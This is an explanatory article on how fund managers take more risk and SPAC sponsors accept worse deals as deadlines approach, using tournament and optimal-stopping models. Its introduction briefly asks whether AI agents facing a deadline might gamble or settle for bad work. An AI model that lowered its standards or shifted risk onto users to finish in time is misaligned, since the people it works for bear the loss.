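# Deadline-driven risk-shifting by fund managers and SPAC sponsors, and what it suggests about AI agents

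## Fund rankings, SPACs and the meaning of risk-shifting

Deadline-driven risk-shifting is a change in how much risk people take with other people's money as the date that decides their own reward approaches. Economists have looked for it among managers of mutual funds, which pool many investors' savings in one portfolio. Some studies, starting with one by Brown, Harlow and Starks in 1996, find that managers who trail their peers halfway through the year take more risk in the remaining months than the leaders do. A related claim is that special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, make worse deals as their deadline approaches. SPACs are listed shell companies that must merge with a real business by a set date or return their investors' money. Economists dispute both findings, especially the first. Together, the findings raise a question about AI agents, which are AI models that use tools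 to pursue a task over many steps. If an agent succeeds only by finishing before a fixed deadline, will it start to gamble, or settle for bad work, as the deadline nears?

### Why the top of the ranking pays

A mutual fund company earns a small percentage of the assets it manages. Ruan and Wei put the assets of US mutual funds at $16 trillion in 2015 and their fee revenue at around $100 billion, or roughly 0.6% of assets. A company can raise that revenue by earning good returns on the money it already manages or by attracting more money. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, saw a conflict of interest between the company and its investors. Investors want the best return for the risk they bear, while the company gains from anything that brings in new money.

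A high place in last year's ranking brings in a great deal of it. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, followed 690 US equity funds between 1971 and 1990. They defined a fund's net flow as the growth in its assets beyond what its own return would have produced:

flow = (A₁ − A₀ × (1 + R)) / A₀

where A₀ and A₁ are the fund's assets at the start and end of the year and R is its return over that year. Each year they sorted the funds of each type into twenty groups by return, then measured the flow in the following year. Across the bottom four-fifths of the ranking, a better place brought only a little more money, and the very worst funds suffered no marked penalty. In the top fifth, flows rose steeply with rank. One weakness of the data is that the vendor had deleted the history of funds that closed before 1987, so some of the worst failures are missing, although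 Sirri and Tufano had complete records for 1987 to 1990 to check against.

The pattern is similar in newer data. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, ranked funds within twelve investment styles for each calendar year from 1999 to 2022. The top 5% of funds grew by nearly 12% from new money over the next year, and flows again rose most sharply in the top fifth.

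Sirri and Tufano argue that investors behave like this because choosing a fund takes work and most households do little of it. They compared the choice to buying a car. In 1994 the average fund account held $17,325 and the average new car cost $18,657, and buyers of both face many models and a lot of advertising. Winning funds are easy to find because magazines write about them and fund companies promote them. Flows responded most strongly to performance among funds with higher fees, and Sirri and Tufano took higher fees as a sign of more marketing. Chen and colleagues add that star ratings also matter, since five-star funds attract substantially more money than four-star funds. They also point out that a high return may be a real, if noisy, sign of skill.

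Investors' weak reaction to the lowest-ranked funds may be sensible too. According to *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns*, funds tend to drop strategies that failed, so a bad year is a weaker guide to future returns than a good one.

This relation is called convex, meaning that from the middle or upper part of the ranking, a step up earns more than an equal step down loses. Suppose a fund with $1 billion charges 1% a year, and that finishing near the top brings in 12% in new money, finishing in the middle 2%, and finishing near the bottom nothing. The next year's fee is then $11.2 million, $10.2 million or $10 million. A fund in the middle would therefore gain $1 million in fees by rising to the top and lose $200,000 by falling to the bottom. If the manager keeps the fund in the middle, the company collects $10.2 million for certain. If the manager takes a gamble with even odds of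 landing at the top or the bottom, it collects $10.6 million on average. The gamble would still raise the average fee if the chance of success were only one in five. This example leaves out gains and losses on the portfolio itself, which also change the fee. Investors benefit from the extra risk only if the gamble also has a better expected return.

The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because real investors do sometimes leave bad funds. Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, separated new purchases from withdrawals. They found a convex relation from the middle of the ranking to the top, but a concave one from the bottom to the middle, mainly because withdrawals respond strongly to poor results. A fund in the lower half may therefore have a lot to lose by falling further. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows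 and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that flows also became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, which reduced the reward for reaching the top. Chen and colleagues still find convexity in data almost entirely from after 2000, so the incentive seems to have weakened but not disappeared.

### The life of a SPAC

A private company that wants a stock market listing normally holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It can instead merge with a SPAC, which has already held its own IPO. Ursa Major, a US maker of rocket and missile propulsion, agreed to a $2.3 billion SPAC merger in August 2026. Its chief executive told Srivastava and Kalita (2026), in *Analysis-Defense, space firms turn to SPACs as investor appetite soars*, that the company did not want the market to dictate its timing.

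The SPAC market is large again after a collapse. Ritter (2026), in *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs*, counts 613 offerings in 2021, 31 in 2023 and 144 in 2025. The 2025 offerings raised about $27 billion. In November 2026, Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC IPO tracker* (2026) listed 158 offerings for the year so far, worth $30.6 billion, though the monthly number had dropped from 27 in February to six in October.

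In *SPACs*, Gahng, Ritter and Zhang (2023) describe how a SPAC usually begins. A sponsor, often a private equity firm or a former executive, founds the shell and sells units to investors at $10 each. A unit consists of one share and, usually, a fraction of a warrant, a right to buy a further share at $11.50 within five years of a merger. The bank that underwrites the offering takes 2% of the proceeds immediately. The sponsor replaces that money with its own so that the trust account holds at least $10 for every public share.

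The sponsor then searches for a target. It may not have one picked out in advance, and it usually has 18 to 24 months to find one. Once it has agreed terms with a company, the shareholders vote on the merger. Each shareholder also decides separately whether to redeem, which means taking back $10 plus interest instead of a stake in the merged company. Investors who redeem keep their warrants. Scott and Gulliver point out in *No, SPACs Do Not Dilute Investors* that nobody outside the deal learns how many shareholders have redeemed until after the merger, so each shareholder has to choose without that information.

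Redemptions reduce the cash in the trust, so the target usually insists on a minimum amount, and the sponsor often brings in private investors to supply some of it. The merger closes if the vote passes and the minimum is met. If the deadline arrives without a merger, the SPAC liquidates and the public shareholders get the trust money back.

| | If a merger closes | If the SPAC liquidates |
|---|---|---|
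| Sponsor | Keeps the promote (typically 20% of the SPAC's shares) and its warrants | Gets nothing, and loses the money it put in |
| Underwriter | Earns 5.5% of the proceeds: 2% at the IPO and 3.5% at the merger | Keeps only the first 2% |
| Public shareholders | Own shares in the merged company, or take $10 plus interest | Take $10 plus interest |
| Warrant holders | Can buy shares at $11.50 for up to five years | Get nothing |

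Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million units for $200 million. On the terms that Gahng and colleagues report, the sponsor pays about $25,000 for 5 million shares and puts in roughly another $7 million to cover the underwriter's first fee and the cost of the search. If the sponsor finds a poor target and the merged company's shares drop to $4, an investor who kept the shares loses $6 of every $10, but the sponsor's shares are worth $20 million. If the sponsor lets the SPAC liquidate instead, the investor loses nothing and the sponsor loses about $7 million. The underwriter receives $11 million in fees if the merger goes through and $4 million if the SPAC liquidates. Dimitrova (2017) notes in *Perverse incentives of special purpose acquisition companies* that in many cases the same underwriter advises the SPAC on the merger.

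Sponsors take home somewhat less than the contract provides. On average, they gave up 17% of the promote in the mergers that Gahng and colleagues studied, and more when many shareholders redeemed. Sponsors still made an average net gain of $51 million per SPAC.

Although the deadline sets up this conflict, Gahng and colleagues suggest that it exists to protect investors, so that a fruitless search cannot tie up their money indefinitely. Redemption also protects them, since shareholders who dislike a deal can take their money back and may cause the deal to fail by doing so. This safeguard used to be stronger. In the SPACs of 2004 to 2010 that Dimitrova studied, a merger typically failed if more than about 20% of investors asked for their money back. In Ritter's figures for 2024, the average redemption rate for mergers that closed was above 90% in every quarter. It had fallen to 68% by the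 last quarter of 2025.

Warrants weaken the check further. Leal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clauses with Claws* that warrants expire worthless without a merger, so a shareholder who also holds them has a reason to approve a deal that is bad for the shares. That shareholder can vote yes, redeem the shares, and keep the warrants.

Those who stay in then bear the cost of a bad deal. Researchers disagree about how much the SPAC structure itself costs them. Scott and Gulliver, who defend SPACs, calculate that a $10 share in the median SPAC was worth $9.45 just after the merger, a smaller loss than the 20% underpricing they take as typical of an ordinary IPO. Gahng and colleagues estimate the cost to the company going public, with a median of 15.1% of its market value for a SPAC merger against 3.2% for an ordinary IPO. The argument about deadlines depends on whether the sponsor chose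 a good company, which neither estimate measures.

### Riskier choices and worse choices

Risk-shifting means changing how risky one's choices are because of one's own payoff, when others bear part of the loss. A manager who buys more volatile shares because they have become cheap is not risk-shifting in this sense, even if the fund's returns then swing more widely, because investors pay managers to make such choices. Huang, Sialm and Zhang use the term more loosely in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, for changes in a fund's level of risk, and then examine the reasons for them. They found that funds that raised their risk later performed worse than funds that kept it steady, which fits self-interest better than skill as an explanation.

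Lowering standards means accepting a worse option than one would have accepted earlier, which is different from risk-shifting. The acceptance threshold is the lowest quality of deal that a searcher will take at a given moment. In Leal and colleagues' model, the sponsor's threshold falls as liquidation approaches, but a deal accepted late need not be more uncertain than one accepted early.

A fund manager who swaps a portfolio that will return 5% for one that will return either 15% or minus 5%, with even odds, widens the spread of outcomes without changing the expected return. A SPAC sponsor who turns down a company worth $8 a share in the sixth month, then accepts an equally predictable one, also worth $8, in the twenty-second, has lowered the standard for a deal but is taking the same risk.

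The claim about trailing funds concerns risk-shifting, which researchers test mainly with volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns. The SPAC claim is mostly that sponsors lower their standards, and the evidence is that late mergers earn lower returns, as Dimitrova reports and Leal and colleagues also find. A sponsor that lowers its standards may also somewhat prefer a volatile target, because it holds warrants, which gain value when a share price swings widely. But a SPAC can also overpay for a stable business, so a low return on a late merger does not by itself show that the sponsor sought risk.

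### After the deadline

Chen and colleagues treat each calendar year as a separate contest because a fund's ranking year ends on 31 December and another begins the next day. A fund that finishes badly keeps most of its assets and goes on earning fees, and its manager has another year to recover. But a manager can be fired after a bad enough year, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fear of this may restrain managers who are far behind.

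A SPAC that misses its deadline ceases to exist. The sponsor earns the promote only if a merger closes in time, so a deal that would have closed a month late is worth no more to it than no deal. Dimitrova describes managers in this position as preferring any acquisition to none.

The deadline is somewhat flexible. A sponsor can ask shareholders to vote for an extension, but it has to offer them redemption again, and it often pays a few cents a share to persuade them to stay. Sponsors can also launch another SPAC. ICR (2026), a communications and advisory firm, attributes about 58% of SPAC offerings in the first quarter of 2026 to repeat issuers, and freewritings.law's *The Resurgence of SPACs* (2026) describes many sponsors as on their second or third. Sponsors raise money largely on their reputation, so one who hopes to do so again has a reason to turn down a terrible deal even in the last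 month, although that means losing the whole promote on the current SPAC.

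## Theory: why someone behind near the end gains from risk

A convex reward gives a fund manager some reason to gamble at any time of year. How much a gamble helps depends on how far the fund is from a top place and how much of the year is left.

### The chance of catching up

Suppose a manager is g percentage points short of the return that will earn a top place. Let σ be the annual volatility of the fund's return relative to that target, and τ the time left in years. Assume that extra risk brings no extra return on average, so the expected change in the gap is zero. If each day's return is independent of the last, the variances add up, and the standard deviation over the rest of the year is σ√τ. With normally distributed returns, the manager catches up when a standard normal variable exceeds g/(σ√τ):

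chance of catching up = 1 − Φ(g / (σ√τ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a manager who is behind, raising σ shrinks the fraction and raises the chance, though never above one-half. For a leader, g is negative, and extra volatility makes the fund more likely to lose its place.

For a manager 4 points behind, the formula gives these chances:

| Time left | Volatility of 5% | Volatility of 15% | Gain from the extra risk |
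|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13% | 35% | 22 points |
| Three months | 5% | 30% | 24 points |
| One month | 0.3% | 18% | 17 points |
| One week | Almost zero | 3% | 3 points |

The riskier portfolio multiplies the chance of success by less than three with six months left and by more than sixty with one month left, because a steady portfolio has almost no chance of making up 4 points in a month. But the absolute increase in the chance of success peaks about three months before the end and then shrinks towards zero, so a manager who gambles in late December will probably still fall short.

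The two volatilities in the example are realistic. In Chen and colleagues' data, the part of a fund's volatility that market movements do not explain had a median of 5.6% a year and exceeded 14.1% in only one observation in twenty. To keep a 35% chance with a month left, the manager would need volatility of about 37%, far more than most funds could reach.

The gamble can also help the manager even if it is a bad investment for the fund's investors, who bear the expected loss. Suppose the riskier portfolio loses 1 point on average over the last month. The manager then has to make up 5 points instead of 4, but still has a 12% chance of doing so, compared with 0.3% with the steady portfolio.

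Similar arithmetic describes leads in sport. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, modelled the score difference as a random walk and compared the results with roughly 40,000 games in four sports. The model fit basketball best. They calculated the chance that a lead is never erased, which is lower than the chance that the leader wins. In a random walk, a trailing side that draws level is equally likely to finish ahead or behind, so it draws level twice as often as it finishes ahead. The manager with 15% volatility and a month left would catch the target at some point 36% of the time, but only the year-end position counts.

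The formula assumes the manager picks one level of volatility and keeps to it. Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, worked out the best policy for an investor who can adjust a portfolio continuously and wants only to maximise the probability of reaching a target wealth by a set date. With one risky stock, the policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock ends above a set price and nothing if it ends below. An investor who follows it either reaches the goal or loses the whole stake, because under this objective finishing just short is no better than losing everything.

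### Two managers

In a real contest the target can move, because the manager in front may respond. The simplest case has two managers of equal skill and one prize for whoever is ahead at the end. Each can choose any level of risk up to some maximum, at no cost, and their bets are independent. Chen and colleagues prove that late in the contest the leader takes no risk and the trailing manager takes the maximum.

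The proof compares what the leader could gain and lose by taking risk. A leader who takes none finishes at the current level and wins if the rival ends below it. A gamble instead moves the leader up or down by the same amount with equal odds. The upward move turns a loss into a win if the rival finishes just above the leader's old level, and the downward move turns a win into a loss if the rival finishes just below it. The rival's most likely final return is lower than the leader's level, so the rival is more likely to finish just below that level than just above it. The gamble therefore loses the leader more wins than it gains. For the trailing manager, it gains more wins than it loses, so more risk always helps.

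Suppose a leader is 4 points ahead with six months left, and the trailing rival takes the maximum volatility of 15%. The leader wins 65% of the time by taking no risk and 61% of the time by also taking the maximum.

This is the standard argument for expecting trailing funds to gamble. Goriaev, Palomino and Prat (2001), in *Mutual fund tournament*, also modelled two managers who care about their ranking, and there too the one who is behind takes more risk. But the two-manager contest does little to determine how much risk either manager takes at the start. In Chen and colleagues' version, any level of risk in the first half of the year is consistent with equilibrium, so it is unclear whether the trailing manager has to raise risk at midyear or was already at the maximum.

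### Three or more managers

With a third manager, the leader must beat the better of two rivals. The better of two random results tends to be higher than either one alone, with a long tail of very good outcomes. A leader barely ahead of two tied rivals wins only one time in four by taking no risk, since each rival has an even chance of finishing higher. The leader wins one time in three by taking as much risk as they do.

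Chen and colleagues show that the leader's choice depends on the size of the lead. If the leader's return so far is below the most likely value of the best rival's final return, the leader should take the maximum risk. If it is above the median of the best rival's final return, the leader should take no risk, which Chen and colleagues call locking in. Between those two points, the leader should take either the maximum risk or none, depending on how much risk the rules allow.

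The time remaining also affects whether a leader should lock in. Suppose a leader is 4 points ahead of two rivals who are level with each other, and maximum volatility is again 15%. With six months left, the leader wins 42% of the time by locking in and 44% by taking full risk. With one month left, the leader wins 68% of the time by locking in and 61% by taking full risk. The smallest lead worth locking in falls from about 5.6 points at six months to about 2.3 at one month, because the rivals have less time to make up ground. Chen and colleagues reason the same way in their introduction, although a sentence in their conclusion states the opposite. The required lead also rises with the number of rivals, to more than 15 points against ten level rivals with six months left.

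Every manager takes the maximum risk at the start of the year, because being ahead at the interim date gives a manager the option of locking in the lead. Managers who fall behind stay at the maximum until the end, so they cannot raise their risk. Only the leader reduces risk, and only when the lead is large enough.

In this model, trailing funds take more risk than leading funds in the second half of the year, as the standard argument predicts, but only because the leaders have reduced their risk. Chen and colleagues' test on fund data supports the prediction about leaders, but trailing funds in their sample also reduced risk, which the model does not explain.

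For simplicity, the model leaves out the fee on existing assets and assumes that second place earns nothing and that all managers are equally skilled. Chen and colleagues argue that the main result still holds if the prize goes to everyone in the top fifth. They also consider managers who can bet on the whole market as well as on individual shares. A leader can keep the gap unchanged by copying a market bet, so a trailing manager has a reason to choose shares that the leader does not hold.

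### When the leader takes more risk

In some models where managers have only one risky option, the leader may be the one who gambles. Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, considered two managers who each choose between a risky portfolio and a safe one. According to Hallahan and Faff, in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*, Taylor's prediction depends on whether the managers compete against a fixed benchmark, such as a share index, or against each other. With a benchmark, the trailing manager gambles and the leader copies the index. When they compete with each other, the leader expects the trailing manager to gamble and does the same to protect the lead. The trailing manager, foreseeing this, has more reason to play safe.

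Suppose, for simplicity, that both managers can hold either cash or the same share fund. If they make the same choice, the gap stays as it is and the leader wins. If they choose differently, the trailing manager wins when shares move far enough in the right direction. The leader therefore wants their choices to match, and the trailing manager wants them to differ. Either would be easier to beat if predictable, so both choose at random with certain odds.

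Suppose the gap is 4 points and shares return 2% on average over the remaining six months, with an annual volatility of 15%. Shares then have a 43% chance of rising by more than 4%, which would let a trailing manager in shares overtake a leader in cash. They have a 29% chance of falling by more than 4%, which would let a trailing manager in cash overtake a leader in shares. Because the first case is more likely, the leader guards against it by holding shares about 60% of the time, while the trailing manager holds them about 40% of the time. If the average return on shares were zero, both would hold them half the time. This version of the reversal therefore requires both a shared risk and a positive return for bearing it.

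Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, made a similar prediction for an industry so large that no single manager affects the average. In their model, managers hold a stock and a bond with the same expected return, and they cannot borrow or sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). Each extra point of return relative to the industry average attracts more new money than the last, so each manager wants to end up as far from the average as possible. This means each wants a high tracking error, which is the volatility of the difference between a fund's return and its benchmark's.

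Suppose that every fund began the year with $100 and that the average fund still has $100, half of it in the stock. If the stock rises or falls by 10%, the average fund gains or loses $5. A leading fund with $110 would gain or lose $11 if it held only the stock, which differs from the average fund's gain or loss by $6. If it held only the bond, the difference would be $5, so it chooses the stock. For a trailing fund with $90, the difference would be $4 with the stock and $5 with the bond, so it chooses the bond.

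Both funds are gambling on their rank, but the trailing fund's returns hardly vary. A researcher who measured its volatility would conclude that it had become cautious, even though its tracking error would show a large bet against the market. Basak and Makarov argue that researchers who found more volatility among leading funds were therefore wrong to treat it as evidence against tournament behaviour.

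This result depends on how risk-averse managers are. In Basak and Makarov's main numerical example, managers with a relative risk aversion above about 1.2 (zero means indifference to risk) chose almost the same portfolio whatever their rank. The cut-off rose to 5 when the reward was flat until a fund beat the average by 10 points and then climbed. Basak and Makarov consider an average risk aversion of 3 realistic, so the shape of the reward could determine whether a typical manager responds to the ranking.

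Without the limits on borrowing and short selling, managers whose reward curves upward everywhere would want positions of unlimited size. Basak and Makarov could remove the limits only for managers who were cautious over at least some range of outcomes. Leading managers still took more risk when the reward had the flat section, but they took less when risk aversion outweighed the curve in the reward and stocks paid a premium for risk.

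### Fear of dismissal

The models so far let a manager finish last without any further penalty, but the risk of dismissal adds a second threshold below the manager's current position. Suppose the fund company will fire the earlier manager, who is 4 points short of a top place with six months left, if the fund drops another 6 points relative to the same target. Raising volatility from 5% to 15% improves the chance of a top place by 22 percentage points but increases the chance of dismissal from 4% to 29%. If losing the job would hurt the manager more than a top place would help, the manager does better by keeping volatility low.

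In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison found that dismissal depends more on performance for younger managers than for older ones. How the risk of dismissal varies with performance may also give younger managers a reason to avoid bets that differ from the market, and younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios.

The effect may be different for managers who are very far behind. In the model of *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, risk is roughly U-shaped in past performance. Managers well ahead of their peers take more risk because they are unlikely to lose their jobs. Managers well behind are more likely to be fired, and they also take more risk. This may be because, under the catch-up formula, extra volatility raises the chance of keeping the job for someone who is already below the threshold and will be fired unless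 results improve. Chen and colleagues instead expect a manager with little hope of winning to reduce risk late in the year to avoid finishing last. Both views could be right if they apply to managers on different sides of the point at which dismissal becomes likely.

### The Hail Mary pass

In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, desperate throw by a team that is about to lose. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest between two rivals for a prize. Each pays a running cost while competing. At any moment, each can quit for good, make steady progress, or, as in a Hail Mary, try a risky method whose progress varies. The contest ends at a random time, and whoever is ahead then wins the prize.

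The follower always uses the risky method, however poor its average return, until the gap reaches a certain size, and then quits. If the leader makes steady progress, a follower who does the same stays just as far behind while still spending resources to compete. Only variation can close the gap, so a method that loses ground on average is still better than a reliable one that keeps the follower in second place. If the risky method had no variation, even a slight deficit would make the follower quit immediately.

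The follower stays in the contest longer when the prize is large relative to the running cost, and gives up sooner when the risky method has a worse return. If the contest is likely to end soon, the follower expects to pay the cost for less time but also has less time to catch up. As the expected end comes closer, the gap a follower will tolerate first widens and then narrows.

The leader's choice depends on how good the risky method is. If it is no better on average than steady progress, the leader avoids it. If it is much better, both rivals use it throughout. If it is somewhat better, the leader also uses it when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky step could end the contest at once.

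Liu's contest has no fixed deadline, so the model does not exactly describe a ranking year. It does show that a competitor who falls further behind can take greater and greater risks up to some point and then stop trying. An earlier model by Acker and Duck, as Hallahan and Faff describe it, has no such stopping point. In that model, trailing managers hold more extreme portfolios the further behind they are and the closer the ranking date is.

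### What the prediction depends on

Theory gives no single prediction for trailing funds. The catch-up formula applies directly only to a manager who faces a fixed target, can take independent risks and has nothing to lose by falling further. The other results come from changing one or more of those conditions.

| Model | Trailing manager, late in the contest | Leading manager, late in the contest | Main assumption behind the result |
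|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | Takes maximum risk | Takes none | Each can take separate risks at no cost |
| Three or more managers | Stays at maximum risk | Takes none if the lead is large enough | The leader must beat the best of several rivals |
| Taylor | Is less likely to take the risk | Is more likely to take it | Rivals share one risk and respond to each other |
| Basak and Makarov | Holds bonds, with low volatility but high tracking error | Holds stock | Reward depends on distance from the average, with no borrowing or short selling |
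| Fear of dismissal | Takes less risk, or more if the job is already nearly lost | May take more if the job is secure | A very bad result costs the manager the job |
| Hail Mary | Takes even poor risks, then quits | Usually plays safe if the risk pays badly | Staying in costs money and quitting is possible |

The prize structure matters in all of them. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, studied players who each watch a private random process, decide when to stop it, and are paid by rank. Concentrating the same total reward on fewer places led to riskier results. When the process tended to fall over time, players competing for a single prize gambled longer and lost more on average than players competing for more equal prizes.

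Several of these models also predict the same pattern for different reasons. If trailing funds are more volatile than leading funds in the autumn, the trailing managers may have raised their risk or the leaders may have lowered theirs. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare each fund with its own earlier behaviour and check whether the leaders furthest ahead changed the most.

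## Theory: why a searcher accepts worse deals as time runs out

A SPAC sponsor needs to complete one merger before the deadline, not overtake a rival. Each time it finds a company, it must choose whether to take it or keep looking for a better one. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) traces the mathematics of this choice to Cayley's puzzle about drawing lottery tickets from an urn. Cayley solved the puzzle for four tickets by working backwards from the last draw, and Moser later replaced the tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1.

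### The value of waiting

Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, describes the problem as selling an asset by a deadline. Offers come one at a time from a known distribution, and the seller cannot go back to an offer after refusing it. Let vₙ be the expected result with n offers still to come, and X the next offer. Then

vₙ = E[max(X, vₙ₋₁)]

where v₀ is what the seller gets after refusing everything. A seller looking at an offer with n − 1 more to come should accept it if it is worth more than vₙ₋₁, so the value of waiting is also the acceptance threshold. An extra chance can only help, which means that the threshold falls as chances run out.

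The decline in the threshold depends on the seller having a deadline and being unable to return to earlier offers. Russo (2023), in *Optimal Stopping*, notes that a seller with unlimited time uses the same threshold in every period, because the future always looks the same. Russo also shows that if the seller can keep every offer open and earns interest by selling early, the threshold stays constant until the final period, when the seller takes the best offer so far. A SPAC sponsor cannot count on returning to a company it turned down, since that company may hold its own IPO or find another buyer.

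### Three chances to merge

Suppose a SPAC finds one target per period. A merger is worth q to shareholders, where q is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and liquidation is worth 0. The sponsor gets 1 + q from any merger and nothing from liquidation.

Take first a faithful searcher, who cares only about the shareholders:

- With one chance left, it accepts any q above 0. That happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.5, so the last chance is worth 0.25.
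- With two chances left, it accepts any q above 0.25. That happens 37.5% of the time, with an average gain of 0.625. Otherwise it moves on to the last chance. The value of having two chances is 0.375 × 0.625 + 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.39.
- With three chances left, it accepts any q above 0.39.

The sponsor does the same calculation with its own payoff:

- With one chance left, it accepts everything, because 1 + q is never below 0. The average payoff is 1.
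- With two chances left, it accepts if 1 + q is above 1, which means any q above 0. That happens half the time and pays 1.5 on average. The value of having two chances is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25.
- With three chances left, it accepts if 1 + q is above 1.25, which means any q above 0.25.

| Chances left | Faithful searcher accepts | Sponsor accepts | Gap between thresholds | Average q of the faithful searcher's deals | Average q of the sponsor's deals |
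|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | q above 0.39 | q above 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Two | q above 0.25 | q above 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| One | q above 0 | q above −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Even the faithful searcher lowers its standards as its deadline nears, so its late mergers are worse than its early ones. Lower returns on late SPAC mergers would therefore not by themselves show misconduct.

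The conflict of interest is the gap between the two thresholds, and this gap widens towards the deadline. In this example, the sponsor always behaves like a faithful searcher with one fewer chance left. That makes little difference early in the search, but at the last chance the sponsor accepts companies that a faithful searcher would reject and liquidate instead. Half of the sponsor's last-chance mergers leave shareholders worse off than liquidation would have.

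Late mergers worth less, on average, than the money in the trust would therefore be better evidence of a conflict. A low liquidation rate would also be informative if researchers knew how good the available targets were. The faithful searcher liquidates 22% of the time, and the sponsor never does. Over the whole search, shareholders can expect 0.48 from the faithful searcher and 0.39 from the sponsor.

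### How many targets are left

Real targets do not arrive on schedule. Katriel assumes that offers come at random times but at a steady average rate, and finds an exact formula for the threshold. Let x be the number of targets the searcher still expects to see before the deadline. With the payoffs above, Katriel's formula gives

faithful searcher's threshold = x / (x + 4)

sponsor's threshold = (x − 2) / (x + 2)

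If a target turns up once a month on average, the two thresholds are almost the same with 24 months left, at 0.86 and 0.85. With six months left they are 0.60 and 0.50, and with one month left they are 0.20 and −0.33. The sponsor begins to accept harmful mergers when it expects to see fewer than two more targets. This is the last two months for a sponsor that sees one target a month, and the last six months for a sponsor that sees one every three months.

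A searcher with plenty of targets usually stops long before the deadline. Gnedin's results imply that a searcher with a very large number of draws stops, on average, a third of the way through the available time. A quarter of such searchers are still looking at the halfway point, and about 1% are still looking when the last tenth of the time begins. The conflict over late deals therefore matters most for sponsors who see few targets or whose early targets were poor.

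### Do people search like this?

Cox and Oaxaca (1992), in *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property*, tested the theory on 30 students who looked for a job in a laboratory game. Each search lasted up to 20 periods, and offers ranged from 1 to 10. In half of the searches, before seeing each offer, the students had to write down the lowest one they would take, and the experimenters held them to it.

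The students earned $21.44 on average, close to the $22.44 that perfect play would have earned with the same draws. Across all of Cox and Oaxaca's experiments, the best strategy for someone indifferent to risk correctly predicted when 76% of 1,080 searches would end. A crude rule, under which the searcher holds out for at least 6 until the last period and then takes anything, correctly predicted 75%.

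Cox and Oaxaca could reject both explanations only because they had the written minimums. These fitted a model in which people dislike risk and therefore set their minimums at or below those of a risk-neutral searcher. The students were searching on their own behalf, so the experiment did not test conflicts of interest. It does show a difficulty for research on SPACs, because outsiders see the completed deals and their dates but never the sponsor's threshold for accepting a deal. The dates alone may not show whether that threshold fell gradually or collapsed at the end.

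### A sponsor who needs approval

In the worked example, nobody can stop the sponsor from completing a bad merger. Leal and colleagues add shareholder approval. In Leal and colleagues' model, targets again arrive at random times, and the sponsor sees the quality of each one. If the sponsor proposes a merger, shareholders approve it with probability p, which is higher for better targets. An approved merger pays the sponsor Π, which also rises with quality. A failed proposal costs the sponsor δ, and the search then continues. If V is the value of continuing, the sponsor proposes a merger when

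p × (Π − V) ≥ (1 − p) × δ

The left side is the expected gain from success, and the right side is the expected cost of failure. V falls to zero as the deadline approaches, which raises the left side for any given target, so a target not worth proposing earlier can become worth proposing. Leal and colleagues prove that the acceptance threshold falls continuously over the life of the SPAC.

The need for shareholder approval can keep the sponsor's threshold from falling to its minimum. Suppose that the sponsor still gets 1 + q from a merger, that shareholders approve with probability (1 + q)/2, and that a failed proposal costs the sponsor 0.1. At the last moment, the sponsor proposes only targets with q above −0.6. A target at that threshold has a one-in-five chance of approval, so the expected gain of 0.2 × 0.4 equals the expected cost of 0.8 × 0.1. Without the vote, the threshold would fall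 to −1. The vote protects shareholders less if they approve bad mergers to preserve the value of their warrants. Leal and colleagues use the model to argue that certain contract clauses can strengthen this protection.

Leal and colleagues treat the falling threshold as a reason for sponsors to abandon the standards they promised to investors. But their model does not include a searcher who acts in investors' interest for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the decline comes from self-interest.

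The model also predicts that SPACs will merge at a faster rate as the deadline approaches, because sponsors lower their threshold and accept more targets. In the worked example, the share of targets that the sponsor accepts rises from 38% to 50% and then to 100%. However, Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the merger rate could also rise because sponsors search harder towards the end.

### Could a better contract prevent the decline?

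*In Search of a Unicorn* (Feng, Luo and Michaeli, 2023) finds that a searcher's standards fall as time runs out even under the best contract an investor could write, not just under the standard SPAC contract.

In the model, an investor pays for a search that an agent, such as a SPAC sponsor, carries out. If the investor could see everything, she would set one threshold for accepting a deal and never change it. She would also keep searching until a target met it, because without a deadline a good one could always still turn up.

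Only the agent sees when a target arrives and how good it is. An agent with an excellent target could pass it off as a mediocre one and do less work for the same pay, so the investor has to pay more for better targets to get an honest report. But then the agent is tempted to hide a decent target and wait for a better one. The risk in this part of the model is that the agent waits too long, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about SPAC sponsors.

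To prevent this, the investor gives the agent a budget that shrinks over time. If the budget runs out before the agent reports a suitable target, the search ends and the agent gets nothing. This gives the agent a reason to report targets promptly, but ending the search also hurts the investor, who earns money only from a completed deal. So she lowers the threshold as the budget shrinks, to make a deal more likely before time runs out. Near the end, she accepts the next target whatever its quality.

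Feng and colleagues prove that the threshold is always lower than the one she would set with full information, and that it keeps falling. They call the difference overinvestment, meaning she accepts targets she would have rejected if she could have observed the search.

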